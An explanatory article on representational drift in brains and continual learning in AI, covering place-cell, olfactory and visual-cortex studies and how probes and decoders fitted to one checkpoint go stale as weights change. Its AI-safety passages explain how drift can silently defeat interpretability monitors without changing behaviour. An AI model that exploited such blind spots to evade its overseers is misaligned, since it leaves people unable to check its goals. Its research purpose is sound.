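# Representational drift and continual learning as obstacles to interpreting world models

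## What it means to interpret a system that keeps learning

Representational drift is a slow change in the brain activity that represents something familiar, such as a place or a smell, while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists could study it properly only once they had imaging methods that follow the same neurons for weeks or months. It matters for AI because some researchers expect future AI systems to learn continuously while in use, as brains do. Anyone who wants to check what such a system represents, or what goal it is pursuing, has to read its internal activity, and the way that activity encodes information may be changing. If the system never stops changing, they also need to know how long an interpretation stays accurate and how much work it takes to update.

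### Neurons, units and codes

Neurons pass signals to each other across junctions called synapses, and the strength of a synapse determines how far activity in one neuron drives activity in the next. Many neurons respond to something in particular, such as place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus (a brain structure important for navigation and recent memories) that fire when the animal is in a particular location. Plotting a place cell's firing against the animal's position gives a tuning curve. More generally, a neuron's "tuning" is what it responds to and how strongly. According to *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, one thing people can mean when they say that the brain represents the world is that it contains neurons tuned to outside variables.

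A single place cell indicates an animal's position only roughly. It may stay silent on one run through its location and fire on the next, and when it is silent, the animal could be anywhere in the room. By recording a few hundred cells together, an experimenter can usually locate the animal quite precisely. Information that many neurons carry jointly is called a population code.

The firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a 100-dimensional space. The point moves as the animal moves, often staying within a small part of the space that resembles a curved sheet. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) notes that individual neurons can change their tuning while the population stays within a stable structure of this kind. A change in some neurons therefore doesn't show whether the code as a whole has changed.

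An artificial neural network has units in place of neurons and numerical weights in place of synapses. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer in Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives the standard account: the weights begin as random numbers, training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs, and the network learns by changing its weights. Activations are the temporary values of the internal units while the network processes one input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

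### The world model of a brain-like AGI

An agent learns, among other things, a world model, which represents how things are and predicts what will happen, including the effects of actions the agent might take. If a system has a good world model, an analyst would look in that model for concepts such as "my supervisor" or "the off switch".

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has written at length about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system that keeps learning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intelligent things people do, and a brain-like AGI would use principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that has not yet been invented in AI. Such a system learns from rewards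 and uses its world model to predict the likely results of an action before taking it.

He divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it by volume, mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, "learns from scratch", as he puts it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). The signals these areas produce are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and become useful through learning within its lifetime. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a magazine essay on his work, describes this learning subsystem as the part that models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes ready-made and supplies the innate drives.

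Byrnes is confident of this division but finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists share it, and he expects researchers who believe in innate cognitive modules, such as Steven Pinker, to reject it. Who is right about brains matters little for interpretation, because one consequence of the division, that no programmer wrote the contents, already holds for most artificial networks. Byrnes describes the world model of a brain-like AGI as a huge store of unlabelled information, with entries ranging from the usual colour of tyres to a trick for some hard-to-describe type of maths problem. Since nobody wrote the entries, nobody has a list of what each one represents, and someone has to label them afterwards.

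### What an interpretation claims

An interpretation is a claim that a pattern of activity means a particular thing, such as "these 40 neurons together give the mouse's position" or "activity in this direction means that the sentence is in French". A feature is a direction or unit that an analyst has matched to a concept.

The usual test for a brain is a decoder, a fitted rule that estimates a variable from recorded activity. The experimenter records neurons while a camera tracks a mouse, fits the rule on part of the recording, and checks whether it gives the right positions on the rest. A probe is the equivalent for an artificial network. The analyst might run the network on a few thousand sentences in French and other languages, save the activations, train a small classifier on them to distinguish French from the other languages, and test it on new sentences.

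A decoder or probe that passes its test shows that an outside observer can recover the information from the system's activity. To find out whether the system uses that information, the analyst needs to intervene by changing the activity directly and watching the output. If pushing the activations along the supposed "French" direction makes the network continue an English text in French, that is stronger evidence for the label than a classifier's score could provide.

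All these tests apply only to the weights the network had when it was tested. A network with weights *θ* produces activations *h*(*x*; *θ*) for input *x*, and *z*(*x*) is the property of interest, such as the language of a sentence. Fitting a probe means finding a function *g* such that *g*(*h*(*x*; *θ*)) ≈ *z*(*x*) for the network's current weights. If the weights then change to *θ′*, the same sentence produces different activations, and the analyst is applying the old *g* to activations it was never fitted to. The result may still be right, but the original test doesn't guarantee it. A probe or label is stale if it was right when made but has become wrong because the system changed.

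The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) extends the point to the rest of the field. Researchers who map circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation together), identify features or validate interventions are describing a static system, and there are no mature methods for tracking those structures as the system keeps learning. A sound finding about a checkpoint remains true of that checkpoint, but it may not hold for a running system that has learned more since.

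Some changes in a brain leave a researcher's label for a circuit accurate. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. The circuit works like a tally of fights won. Its stored value goes up but keeps the same meaning, so a neuroscientist who had once identified it could go on reading it. Learned structure with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters has no such fixed location for each piece of information, because the learning process determines which weights store what and can later change that arrangement.

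### Frozen and continually learning systems

Today's large language models easily meet the condition, because developers train a model and freeze its weights before evaluating and releasing it. As Transformer explains, telling a deployed model that it did a good job does not change its weights, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up text in a separate database. A probe on a frozen model can still fail on inputs unlike the ones its maker tried, but the maker can always rerun the old inputs through the same weights and recover the same activations. When the developer releases a new version, the analyst has one new checkpoint to study, with a known date.

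The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates a system that keeps learning with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train, evaluate and deploy it, and its weights then update whenever users accept or reject a suggestion or correct a mistake. After six months, its weights differ from those it had in the first month and from those the evaluators tested, but there is no natural point at which one version ended and another began.

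Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" more broadly, for any deployed system that turns its own experience into lasting improvement, whether by storing memories, rewriting its own instructions or updating its weights. The narrower sense, in which the weights change during use, is the useful one for interpretation. A reviewer can read and delete a stored note, but the Oxford group knows of no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern learned into the weights.

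A brain-like AGI would learn continually in the narrow sense, which is one of several reasons Byrnes gives for not counting on interpretability.

### Noise, drift and learning

We can distinguish the kinds of change that matter here using a hypothetical network that detects cheese with two internal units, A and B. When cheese is in front of the camera, the units respond with strengths *a* and *b*, and the output is their sum, which should be 1. At the start, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. An analyst sees that only A responds to cheese and writes down "A means cheese".

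Suppose A gives 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 on four showings of the same cheese. The weights have not changed, and the values scatter around 1. This scatter is noise, and averaging over enough showings removes it. In brains, such noise can come from the random release of neurotransmitter at synapses or from changes in attention.

Suppose that over several weeks *a* falls and *b* rises by the same amount, through 0.5 and 0.5, until *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The output stays at 1 throughout. This is drift, and the analyst's label is now wrong because A no longer responds to cheese. A could even come to respond to something else, such as a cat, with B cancelling the effect on the output. Anyone still relying on the old label would then mistake a cat for cheese. Testing the network on its task would not reveal the problem. Changes that add to A exactly what they take from B lie in the null space of the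 output, which is the set of directions in which activity can change without affecting a given readout.

If instead *a* falls to 0.2 and *b* reaches only 0.1, the output for cheese is 0.3 and the network has begun to forget. If the output climbs towards 1 with training, the network is learning. Large networks can forget abruptly. When developers train one on a new task without special precautions, its activations for the old tasks change a lot and its performance on them collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

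Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, put these distinctions into a formal definition meant to fit brains and artificial networks alike. Representational drift, for them, is a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. A task is a group of inputs about which the system has to make decisions, such as a collection of images to classify or a set of odours to tell apart. They sketch a layered network in which the representation at layer *l* is

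*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ · *w*ₗ + *ε*

where *w*ₗ stands for the weights leading into the layer and *ε* for noise that averages out. Drift is the case in which changes in the weights make Δ*h*ₗ, the difference between the representations at two points in time, greater than zero while the inputs *x* and the outputs *y* stay as they were.

A difference greater than zero would be a weak test on its own, since the noise term produces one between any two recordings. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore add that drift is cumulative and does not revert to an earlier state. With noise alone, a recording from day 30 should differ from day 1 about as much as a recording from day 2 does, whereas with drift the difference grows over time. Two recordings are not enough to tell which is happening, so the researchers recommend long experiments with as many recording sessions as possible. Even then, noise and drift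 cannot be fully separated, because noise that is present while synapses are changing can have lasting effects that contribute to drift.

The definition also applies to one task at a time. If training the two-unit network to recognise butter happens to shift its response to cheese from A to B, the same weight changes count as learning for butter and as drift for cheese. A system that keeps learning could therefore keep changing how it encodes things it still knows.

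People who write about AI policy often use "drift" to mean a change in a model's behaviour. In one of the CodeBot scenarios, users who push back against a refusal mostly turn out to have legitimate reasons, the model learns this, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. By the definition above this is learning, because the behaviour has changed, and an evaluator might notice it by repeating the original refusal tests. Drift in the strict sense leaves behaviour unchanged, so those tests would not detect it, and the first sign may be a probe that has stopped working. A continually learning AI could easily undergo both.

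It is easy to hold the inputs constant for an artificial network. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* presented the same held-out inputs after each new task and measured how far their representation had moved. This is harder with animals and people. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked freely at pictures, some of them repeated, in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more the places people looked differed. So even when the picture on the screen was the same, the input to the visual system changed gradually and cumulatively, which could be mistaken for drift in the neural code.

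Changes in running or arousal raise a similar difficulty because they alter activity across many brain regions at once. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports drift-like change in response to natural images even in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Units there had no reliable representation of those images, so what changed was not a code for them. An analyst with copies of a network's weights can rule out such explanations by replaying identical inputs through each copy, but a neuroscientist has to measure the animal's behaviour as closely as possible and subtract the neural activity it explains.

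## Place-cell and sensory codes that change over weeks

To show that a neural code has drifted, researchers have to record neurons for weeks and be sure they are tracking the same ones. Most of the evidence comes from mice, and most of that from calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters make the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium is present, then film them through a lens or a small window in the skull. Each neuron appears as a spot that brightens when the cell is active.

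### Following the same neurons

In some experiments the mouse runs freely while wearing a microscope that weighs less than two grams. In others its head is fixed under a much larger microscope while it runs on a treadmill through a virtual maze shown on screens. In both setups the view shifts slightly between sessions, so researchers have to match the cells in one session's images to those in another's.

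Software does most of the matching by lining up the images and pairing spots in about the same place. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, also compared each cell's neighbours, checked the matches by eye, and left out any day on which they weren't confident they had found a cell. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, rated every candidate cell for quality and kept 4,143 of 5,689. Both groups were strict because matching errors look like drift. If the software pairs a cell with its neighbour, the cell will seem to have changed what it responds to.

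Matching cells between recordings gets harder as the gap between them grows. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* matched just over half of the cells across two weeks, and more across shorter intervals. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* notes that imaging software can outline a cell accurately only if the cell fires at least once. A cell missing from a later recording may have gone quiet, or the software may have failed to find it.

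Electrodes detect electrical spikes directly. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, cemented a thin probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull, so that it sat in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. A neuron's spikes have a characteristic shape at a given recording site. After 32 days, a typical neuron's spike shape correlated at 0.97 with its shape on the first day, whereas the spike shapes of different neurons recorded on the same day correlated at only 0.31. This is good evidence that the probes were still recording the same cells.

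The animals also need to have finished learning, or the experimenter will measure learning instead of drift. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, mice practised on two tracks for 8 to 11 days before the researchers began recording from more than 1,000 cells per mouse, every other day for two weeks.

### How researchers score the change

The simplest score is overlap, the share of cells active in one session that are active again in a later one. For place cells, researchers can calculate the same share for cells with a place field, the part of the environment where a cell fires. Overlap depends heavily on how much firing the experimenter requires before counting a cell as active.

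A second approach compares whole patterns. The experimenter writes down the average response of every recorded neuron to a smell as a list of numbers, called a population vector, does the same on a later day, and calculates the correlation *r* between the two lists. Schoonover and colleagues convert this into an angle, *θ* = arccos *r*, so that identical patterns are 0° apart and unrelated patterns 90°. Neurons are noisy, so even two sets of trials from the same day differ by some angle. They subtract that and divide by the time elapsed:

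drift rate = (*θ* between days − *θ* within a day) / number of days

If the two halves of one session differ by 20° and two sessions ten days apart differ by 33°, the code has drifted by the extra 13°, or 1.3° per day.

Marks and Goard use a similar correction for single neurons. Their representational drift index is

RDI = (*C*ₛ − *C*ᵦ) / (*C*ₛ + *C*ᵦ)

where *C*ₛ is the correlation between a neuron's responses on different trials of the same session, and *C*ᵦ is the correlation between trials from different sessions. A neuron that scores 0.6 on both has an index of 0, meaning no drift. If the correlation between sessions falls to 0.2, the index rises to 0.5, and if it falls to zero the index is 1.

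Researchers can also fit a decoder on one day and test it on another. The resulting score is the most useful one for interpretation because it directly measures how fast a decoder loses accuracy. It can give a very different impression from the overlap score, even on the same data.

### Place cells that drop out and come back

Neuroscientists assumed for decades that particular place cells represented a given place. A 2013 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* changed that view. It "blew everyone's mind", says Northwestern University neurobiologist Daniel Dombeck in Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain*. The experimenters trained four mice to run back and forth on an 84-centimetre track and imaged 2,960 cells in hippocampal area CA1 in ten sessions over 45 days.

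About 31% of the cells were active in each session, but which cells were active kept changing. More than half of the cells were active in only one or two of the ten sessions, and fewer than 3% were active in all ten. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25% chance of having one again five days later, and about a 15% chance 30 days later.

When a cell had a place field in both sessions, though, the field was nearly always in the same spot. The median shift was 3.5 centimetres, for fields about 24 centimetres wide. Cells mostly dropped out and came back, and few of their fields moved to new locations.

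The returning cells were enough to locate the mouse. Decoders fitted on one day and tested up to 30 days later had a median error of roughly 7 to 13 centimetres, so the code is fairly stable when measured by decoding, even though it is very unstable when measured by overlap. But the decoders were built from cells that had place fields on both days, and nobody could have identified those cells from the first day's recording alone. The experimenters also used an early calcium indicator that detects bursts of spikes well but often misses single spikes, so some of the "silent" cells may have been firing a little.

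Later work on mouse CA1 has mostly confirmed the turnover, but has found that individual cells change in more varied ways. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* notes that place fields can move as well as form and disappear. According to *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, several studies using various population-level measures have found that maps of one environment come to differ over time as much as maps of two different environments do. Still, a minority of cells can keep their tuning for months.

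The floating-track experiment contradicts the 2013 result less than it seems to. About 88% of the CA1 cells it detected were active in any given session, and an active cell was around 90% likely to be active in any later one, with no obvious decline over several days. But only about 29% of the cells were sensitive to place, and a cell counted as active if it fired even once, so it could be active every day and still lose its place field.

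### Drift in the parietal cortex

The hippocampus handles recent memories, so a changing code there might not be very surprising. Driscoll and colleagues instead studied the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. Five mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were white or black, the next stretch looked the same on every trial, and at the end the mouse had to turn left if it had seen white and right if it had seen black. The mice had already learned the task, and their performance stayed near-perfect while the researchers imaged this area almost daily for about a month.

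On a typical day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about whether the trial was white-left or black-right. Only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers could find them. For each neuron, Driscoll and colleagues fitted a model that predicted its activity from the mouse's position, its running, the cue and the reward, then tested the model on other days. After about 20 days, a neuron was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to these variables than to have kept it. About 7% of neurons stayed consistent over the whole interval.

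Fewer than 5% of neurons switched from preferring white-left trials to preferring black-right ones, or the other way round. Most simply gained or lost a preference. A neuron that loses its preference harms an old decoder less than one that switches, because a switched neuron pushes the decoder toward the wrong answer. Old decoders therefore still performed better than chance, although they got steadily worse, and they did better with 100 neurons than with 30.

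This experiment is stronger evidence of drift than most because the mice needed the area for the task. When the researchers silenced it in a separate group of mice, accuracy fell from about 85% to just above chance, so the changing activity was probably part of what the animals used to choose a turn. The mice also did almost perfectly on the first few trials of each day, which makes it unlikely that they forgot the task overnight and relearned it.

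The researchers later taught some of the mice a third and a fourth cue. Activity changed a little more within a session while the mice were learning, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same.

### Drift in the senses

Schoonover and colleagues found that the code for smells in the piriform cortex also changes over weeks, even though an animal would seem to need a steady code to recognise a smell a month later. They gave six mice a panel of four or eight neutral smells, presenting each smell seven times on every eighth day, and followed 379 neurons for 32 days.

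Within a day, the strength of a neuron's response in one set of trials predicted its strength in another with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94. *R*² fell to 0.52 after 8 days, 0.31 after 16 days and 0.08 after 32 days. Fewer than 3% of the neurons responded stably to the panel over the whole period. The angle between population vectors grew by about 1.3° per day, and the fitted curve levelled off at 89.4°, which means the vectors had almost no resemblance.

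Decoders did much worse here than in the parietal cortex. Using only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, a classifier identified the smell 74% of the time on the first day and 33% of the time on day 32, where chance was 25%. Training it on several days at once did not help. The neurons' responses in the first 24 days did not predict which neurons would be most informative on day 32.

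Meanwhile, about the same share of neurons responded to each smell, and a new classifier fitted and tested on the same day did only slightly worse at the end than at the start. An analyst monitoring summary statistics like these would have had little warning that the old classifier no longer worked.

The mice in that experiment smelled odors passively, so there was no task performance to hold constant, as the strict definition of drift requires. In a follow-up, the researchers paired one smell with a foot shock and tested whether mice tried to escape when they smelled it again. The mice kept trying to escape throughout, yet the code for that smell drifted at 1.2° per day, compared with 1.0° for neutral smells. Either the rest of the brain compensates for the change, or another area identifies the smell. Schoonover and colleagues take the second possibility seriously and question whether the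 piriform cortex is where the brain identifies smells.

In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, whether the code drifts depends on what the animal is looking at. Marks and Goard showed 12 mice the same gratings (striped patterns) at 12 orientations and the same 30-second film of natural scenes about once a week for five to seven weeks.

Over four to six weeks, 96% of the orientation-tuned neurons kept their preferred orientation to within one step in the sequence of gratings. Responses to the film changed much more. A neuron might respond strongly at one moment of the film for the first two weeks, then respond at a different moment instead. The drift index for the film was higher than for the gratings in every later session, and it kept rising in most mice.

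About 20% of the neurons responded to both the gratings and the film. Their responses to the gratings stayed steady while their responses to the film drifted. Poor cell matching is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a mismatched cell should look unstable on both. The difference remained when Marks and Goard cut the film into short clips with grey gaps, ran the gratings together without gaps, or used a gentler kind of surgery. In three of the 12 mice, however, the difference was small or not significant, and Marks and Goard could not find out why.

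A neuron's activity can therefore indicate one variable reliably and another unreliably. Franco and Goard (2024), in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, found a similar difference in retrosplenial cortex, an area that links surroundings to actions. They imaged 4,701 neurons in six mice over five days, while the mice used the pattern on the walls of a virtual maze to decide which way to turn. Classifiers fitted on the first day retained their accuracy better for the wall pattern and the outcome of the trial than for the mouse's choice of turn.

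### Codes that stay put

Some neurons hardly drift. In *Long-Term Stability of Visual Pattern Selective Responses of Monkey Temporal Lobe Neurons*, Bondar, Leopold and colleagues (2009) recorded from two monkeys through fine wires implanted in a region where many cells respond selectively to faces and objects. Each cell kept its preferences among a large set of images for as long as the researchers could follow it, sometimes more than two weeks, and the timing of its spikes also stayed similar.

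Later groups have recorded with the same kind of implant for longer. *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization* covers 139 neurons in two monkeys, each followed for 7 to 37 days. Of these neurons, 84% were selective for faces, and the population responded more strongly to new pictures than to familiar ones. Neurons can evidently keep their preference for faces while their response to a particular face changes.

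The way experimenters identify neurons may make tuning in monkey recordings look more stable than it is. In *Audiovisual integration in macaque face patch neurons*, researchers showed the monkeys the same set of pictures every day, partly to confirm from a cell's responses that it was the same cell as before. A neuron whose tuning had changed might fail that test, and the researchers would count it as a new neuron. This procedure is reasonable for studying responses to faces and voices, but it would be a poor way to look for drift.

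Bats are the most interesting exception, because the recordings come from CA1, where mice show so much turnover. Franco and Goard describe work in which CA1 neurons in bats mapped the animals' flights stably over days and weeks, as the bats flew highly reproducible paths in familiar surroundings. Bats may have steadier place cells than mice, or mouse place cells might also look steady if mice repeated their paths as exactly.

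The evidence from the motor system is mixed. Many studies find that neurons in the motor cortex keep the same relationship to a practised movement. Others, as Marks and Goard note, report single neurons that change while the population as a whole stays steady. Driscoll and colleagues call the question controversial and mention a birdsong study that found both stable and changing features in the same brain area.

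Drift rates also differ between regions of the hippocampus. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, a review, reports that in rats CA3 largely kept its map over repeated sessions, CA2 drifted a lot, and CA1 was in between. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment that found the same order across eight ten-minute sessions over a little more than two days. Over this short period, CA1 cells mostly changed how strongly they fired and kept their place fields in the same locations. Within a single session, however, CA3 changed more than CA1, even though it was more stable over days.

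| Region | Animal | Time span | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, CA1 | Mouse | 30 days | About 15% chance that a place cell has a place field again | 2013 track experiment |
| Posterior parietal cortex | Mouse | 10–20 days | About 7% of neurons keep a consistent relationship to the task | Driscoll and colleagues |
| Piriform cortex | Mouse | 32 days | Under 3% of neurons respond stably; old classifier near chance | Schoonover and colleagues |
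| Primary visual cortex, gratings | Mouse | 4–6 weeks | 96% of tuned neurons stay within one orientation step | Marks and Goard |
| Primary visual cortex, film | Mouse | 5–7 weeks | Drift index rises in most animals | Marks and Goard |
| Retrosplenial cortex | Mouse | 5 days | Wall pattern and outcome steadier than choice of turn | Franco and Goard |
| Temporal lobe | Monkey | Sometimes over 2 weeks | Neurons keep their preferences among images | Bondar and colleagues |

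These results support only a rough ranking of cells by stability, because each research group used its own task, interval and score. Such a ranking would put cells that handle simple sights and practised movements at the steady end and those that handle memories, smells and decisions at the other. Driscoll and colleagues suggest something similar. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, which set out to examine several areas together, notes that most studies so far have examined one area at a time.

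Recording method alone could also explain some of the apparent difference between rats and mice, or between older and newer studies. The early evidence for stable place cells came from electrode recordings of a small number of neurons in rats. Marks and Goard point out that electrodes lowered blindly into the brain probably oversample highly active neurons, which may give a false impression of stability. Calcium imaging samples a population more evenly.

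### Did the code change, or the animal?

All these experiments keep the film, the smell or the maze the same, but the animal's gaze, running and alertness can still vary. A skeptic could attribute the drift to the mice losing interest.

*Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* quantifies this worry by reanalysing recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a large public collection that other researchers had already used to document drift in the mouse visual cortex. Mice watched the same 30-second film many times in two blocks more than an hour apart, while instruments recorded their running speed and the size of their pupils, which widen with alertness. Visual cortex neurons responded less similarly across blocks than within a block, as expected from drift.

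But the drop was largest between showings where the animal's pupil size had changed most. In animals whose behaviour changed little between the two blocks, the representation also stayed fairly stable, even though just as much time had passed. According to the reanalysis, a significant part of the apparent drift in these recordings comes from changes in behaviour.

The reanalysis also compares two accounts of how alertness gets into the signal. In the first, alertness works like a volume control on the neuron's response to the film:

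response = *g*(*B*) × *S* + noise

Here *S* is the response to the film, *B* is the animal's behavioural state and *g* is the volume setting. In the second, behaviour adds a signal of its own:

response = *S* + *B* + noise

If alertness scaled the neurons' responses to the film, the neurons that respond most reliably to it should also be the ones most affected by pupil size. The recordings showed no such relationship, which favours the second account. If that account is right, an experimenter who tracks the film but not behaviour may mistake changes in the behavioural signal for a change in how the neurons represent the film.

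The objection that drift reflects changes in arousal is serious for studies that last an hour or two, but its force is less clear for studies that last weeks. Arousal rises and falls, so, like noise, it shouldn't produce differences that keep growing from week to week. Schoonover and colleagues use this argument to rule out arousal as the cause of drift in the piriform cortex.

The eye-tracking experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that behaviour can change steadily in one direction, whereas the argument assumes that it only fluctuates. The more often their participants saw a picture, the smaller the part of it they looked at. To test how this would affect a visual system that never changes, Yuan and colleagues used CORnet-S, an artificial network built to resemble the primate visual system, and kept its weights fixed. For each session, they dimmed the parts of a picture that the participant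 had not looked at and fed the result to the network.

The network's activations differed more when more sessions separated two viewings, in all four of the layers that stand in for areas of the visual system. By the usual scores, the network appeared to be drifting even though its weights were frozen. This shows that changes in gaze could produce the effect, but not how much of the drift in mice comes from gaze, because Yuan and colleagues recorded no brain activity and because people scanning a photograph for five seconds are quite different from mice in front of a screen.

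Gaze would also explain why Marks and Goard found more drift in responses to a film than in responses to gratings. A mouse that looks left sees a different part of the film from one that looks right, whereas a grating looks much the same everywhere. Marks and Goard report that eye movements could not account for the drift. Yuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that research on mice watching films has often ignored gaze or averaged pupil position over each session, which is too coarse to detect a gradual change in what an animal looks at.

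The parietal results are harder to attribute to changes in behaviour. Driscoll and colleagues included running in their model of each neuron's activity, and also compared the trials on which the mice behaved most alike with those on which they behaved least alike. Neural activity was more similar when behaviour was more similar, but this effect was small compared with the change over weeks.

In the piriform cortex, responses to smells that mice met every day drifted at 0.4° per day, while responses to unfamiliar smells drifted at 0.9° per day in the same neurons and sessions. A general change in alertness would presumably have affected both. The classifier failed even on the first 200 milliseconds of the response, when the mice had had little time to start sniffing differently.

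### Drift in a fixed virtual world

The most direct test of the objection is to make every visit as nearly identical as possible and see whether the drift goes away. Dombeck's laboratory did this for *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), published in *Nature*. Simmons (2025) describes the apparatus in *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*. Each mouse ran on a treadmill surrounded by five monitors that showed a virtual track. A cone over its nose, in the same position every day, delivered pine-scented air (α-pinene), and white noise covered stray sounds. The drinking water was always in the same place. The researchers could also limit their comparisons to runs at the same speed.

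Six mice visited an identical environment on five consecutive days. The researchers found 391 place cells on the first day, and 164 of them (42%) had the same place fields on the fifth. Dombeck had expected the identical environment to make the place cells steadier, and has said that he was "quite surprised" when it didn't. In other experiments, the team varied features such as screen brightness and scent strength. Differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour did not detectably change the rate of drift.

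Live Science gives a lower figure for stability, reporting that only 5% to 10% of the recorded cells behaved like textbook place cells. That figure is a share of all recorded cells and counts only those that responded consistently on every visit, whereas the 42% is a share of first-day place cells and comes from comparing the first day with the last.

For mouse CA1, this makes it hard to maintain that drift comes mainly from stray smells, sounds or changes in running speed. But the animal's internal state may still vary. For example, a mouse may pay less attention to the track as the days pass, even if its speed and the smell stay the same. The *Variance and invariance* review reports that place maps in mouse CA1 were far better correlated across sessions when the animals were engaged in a task that required them to notice where they were. The experiment also lasted only five days, and the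 recordings covered perhaps 1% of the neurons in the hippocampus.

GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly. If the changes in CA1 only reflected what the mice were seeing and doing, inhibiting these cells should not have reduced them so much, unless it also changed the animals' behaviour. GoodSmith and colleagues present this inhibition as the first known way to alter drift without altering the animal's sensory or behavioural experience.

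### Excitable cells drift less

Dombeck's team also found that the best predictor of a place cell's stability was its excitability, which is how readily a neuron fires in response to input. More excitable cells drifted less over the following days.

This fits the suspicion that decades of electrode recordings have made the hippocampus look more stable than it is. That would happen if blind electrodes pick up mostly highly active neurons and those neurons are also the most stable. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

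The 2013 experiment looked for a similar pattern and did not find it. The number of sessions in which a cell was active, or had a place field, was unrelated to how often or how strongly it fired. Cells whose place fields were very steady within one session were no more likely than others to return in later sessions. Better indicators may partly explain the newer results, since the one used in 2013 missed many single spikes. *The Precision of Place Fields Governs Their Fate across Epochs of Experience* also conflicts with the 2013 finding, reporting a link between how precise a place field is on one day and how much it drifts afterwards.

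If excitability holds up as a predictor, decoders might last longer if they relied on excitable cells, but the parietal data suggest that decoders restricted to stable cells would often miss the information a mouse needs to choose a turn. Driscoll and colleagues fitted decoders to the 20 most consistent neurons and to the 20 least consistent. The most consistent neurons carried little information about the trial until the mouse was making its turn. For most of the maze, and for gaps of up to about a week, the least consistent neurons made the better decoder.

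### How much is still in dispute

The share of apparent drift that is real, rather than caused by changes in behaviour, seems to differ by brain region. In mouse CA1, there is little doubt that the code drifts, at least over several days. Making the surroundings and the running more uniform in virtual reality did not change the drift rate, so those factors probably account for little of it. It is still unclear how much attention contributes and why results from bats on repeated flights are so different. In the parietal cortex, measured behaviour explains only a small part of the change. Most of the drift in the piriform cortex is probably real too, although no experiment there has been as tightly controlled as the virtual-reality one.

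The dispute is most serious in the visual cortex. Behaviour accounts for a significant part of the change over an hour or so, and could account for anywhere from a modest part to most of the change over weeks. A good test would track exactly where mice look while they watch the same film over several weeks. Yuan and colleagues explain that this is difficult because mice can move their two eyes independently and have no fovea (the small patch of sharp vision that people aim at what they are looking at).

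## What makes the codes change

Drift is possible because a network can usually produce the same behaviour with many different sets of connection strengths. Neuroscientists have proposed three main reasons why a network moves from one set to another: synapses form and disappear whether or not the animal is learning, learning continues after performance has stopped improving, and neurons that already hold old memories also store new ones.

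### Many weight settings, one behaviour

The smallest useful example is a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit *h* and one output *y*:

*h* = *w*₁ · *x*

*y* = *w*₂ · *h*

The output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*, so only the product of the two weights affects behaviour. Suppose the network's task is to copy its input. The weights (1, 1) do this, and so do (2, 0.5), (4, 0.25) and every other pair whose product is 1.

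An analyst who studies the network at (1, 1) finds that *h* always equals *x*. If the weights later move to (2, 0.5), an input of 3 still produces an output of 3, but *h* is now 6. Anyone who still reads *h* as the input will report an input of 6.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, describe it for a network in which weights *U* connect the input *x* to the hidden layer and weights *W* connect the hidden layer to the output, which is *WUx*. Replacing *W* with *WQ* and *U* with *Q*⁻¹*U*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same because *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel, but it changes the hidden activity from *Ux* to *Q*⁻¹*Ux*.

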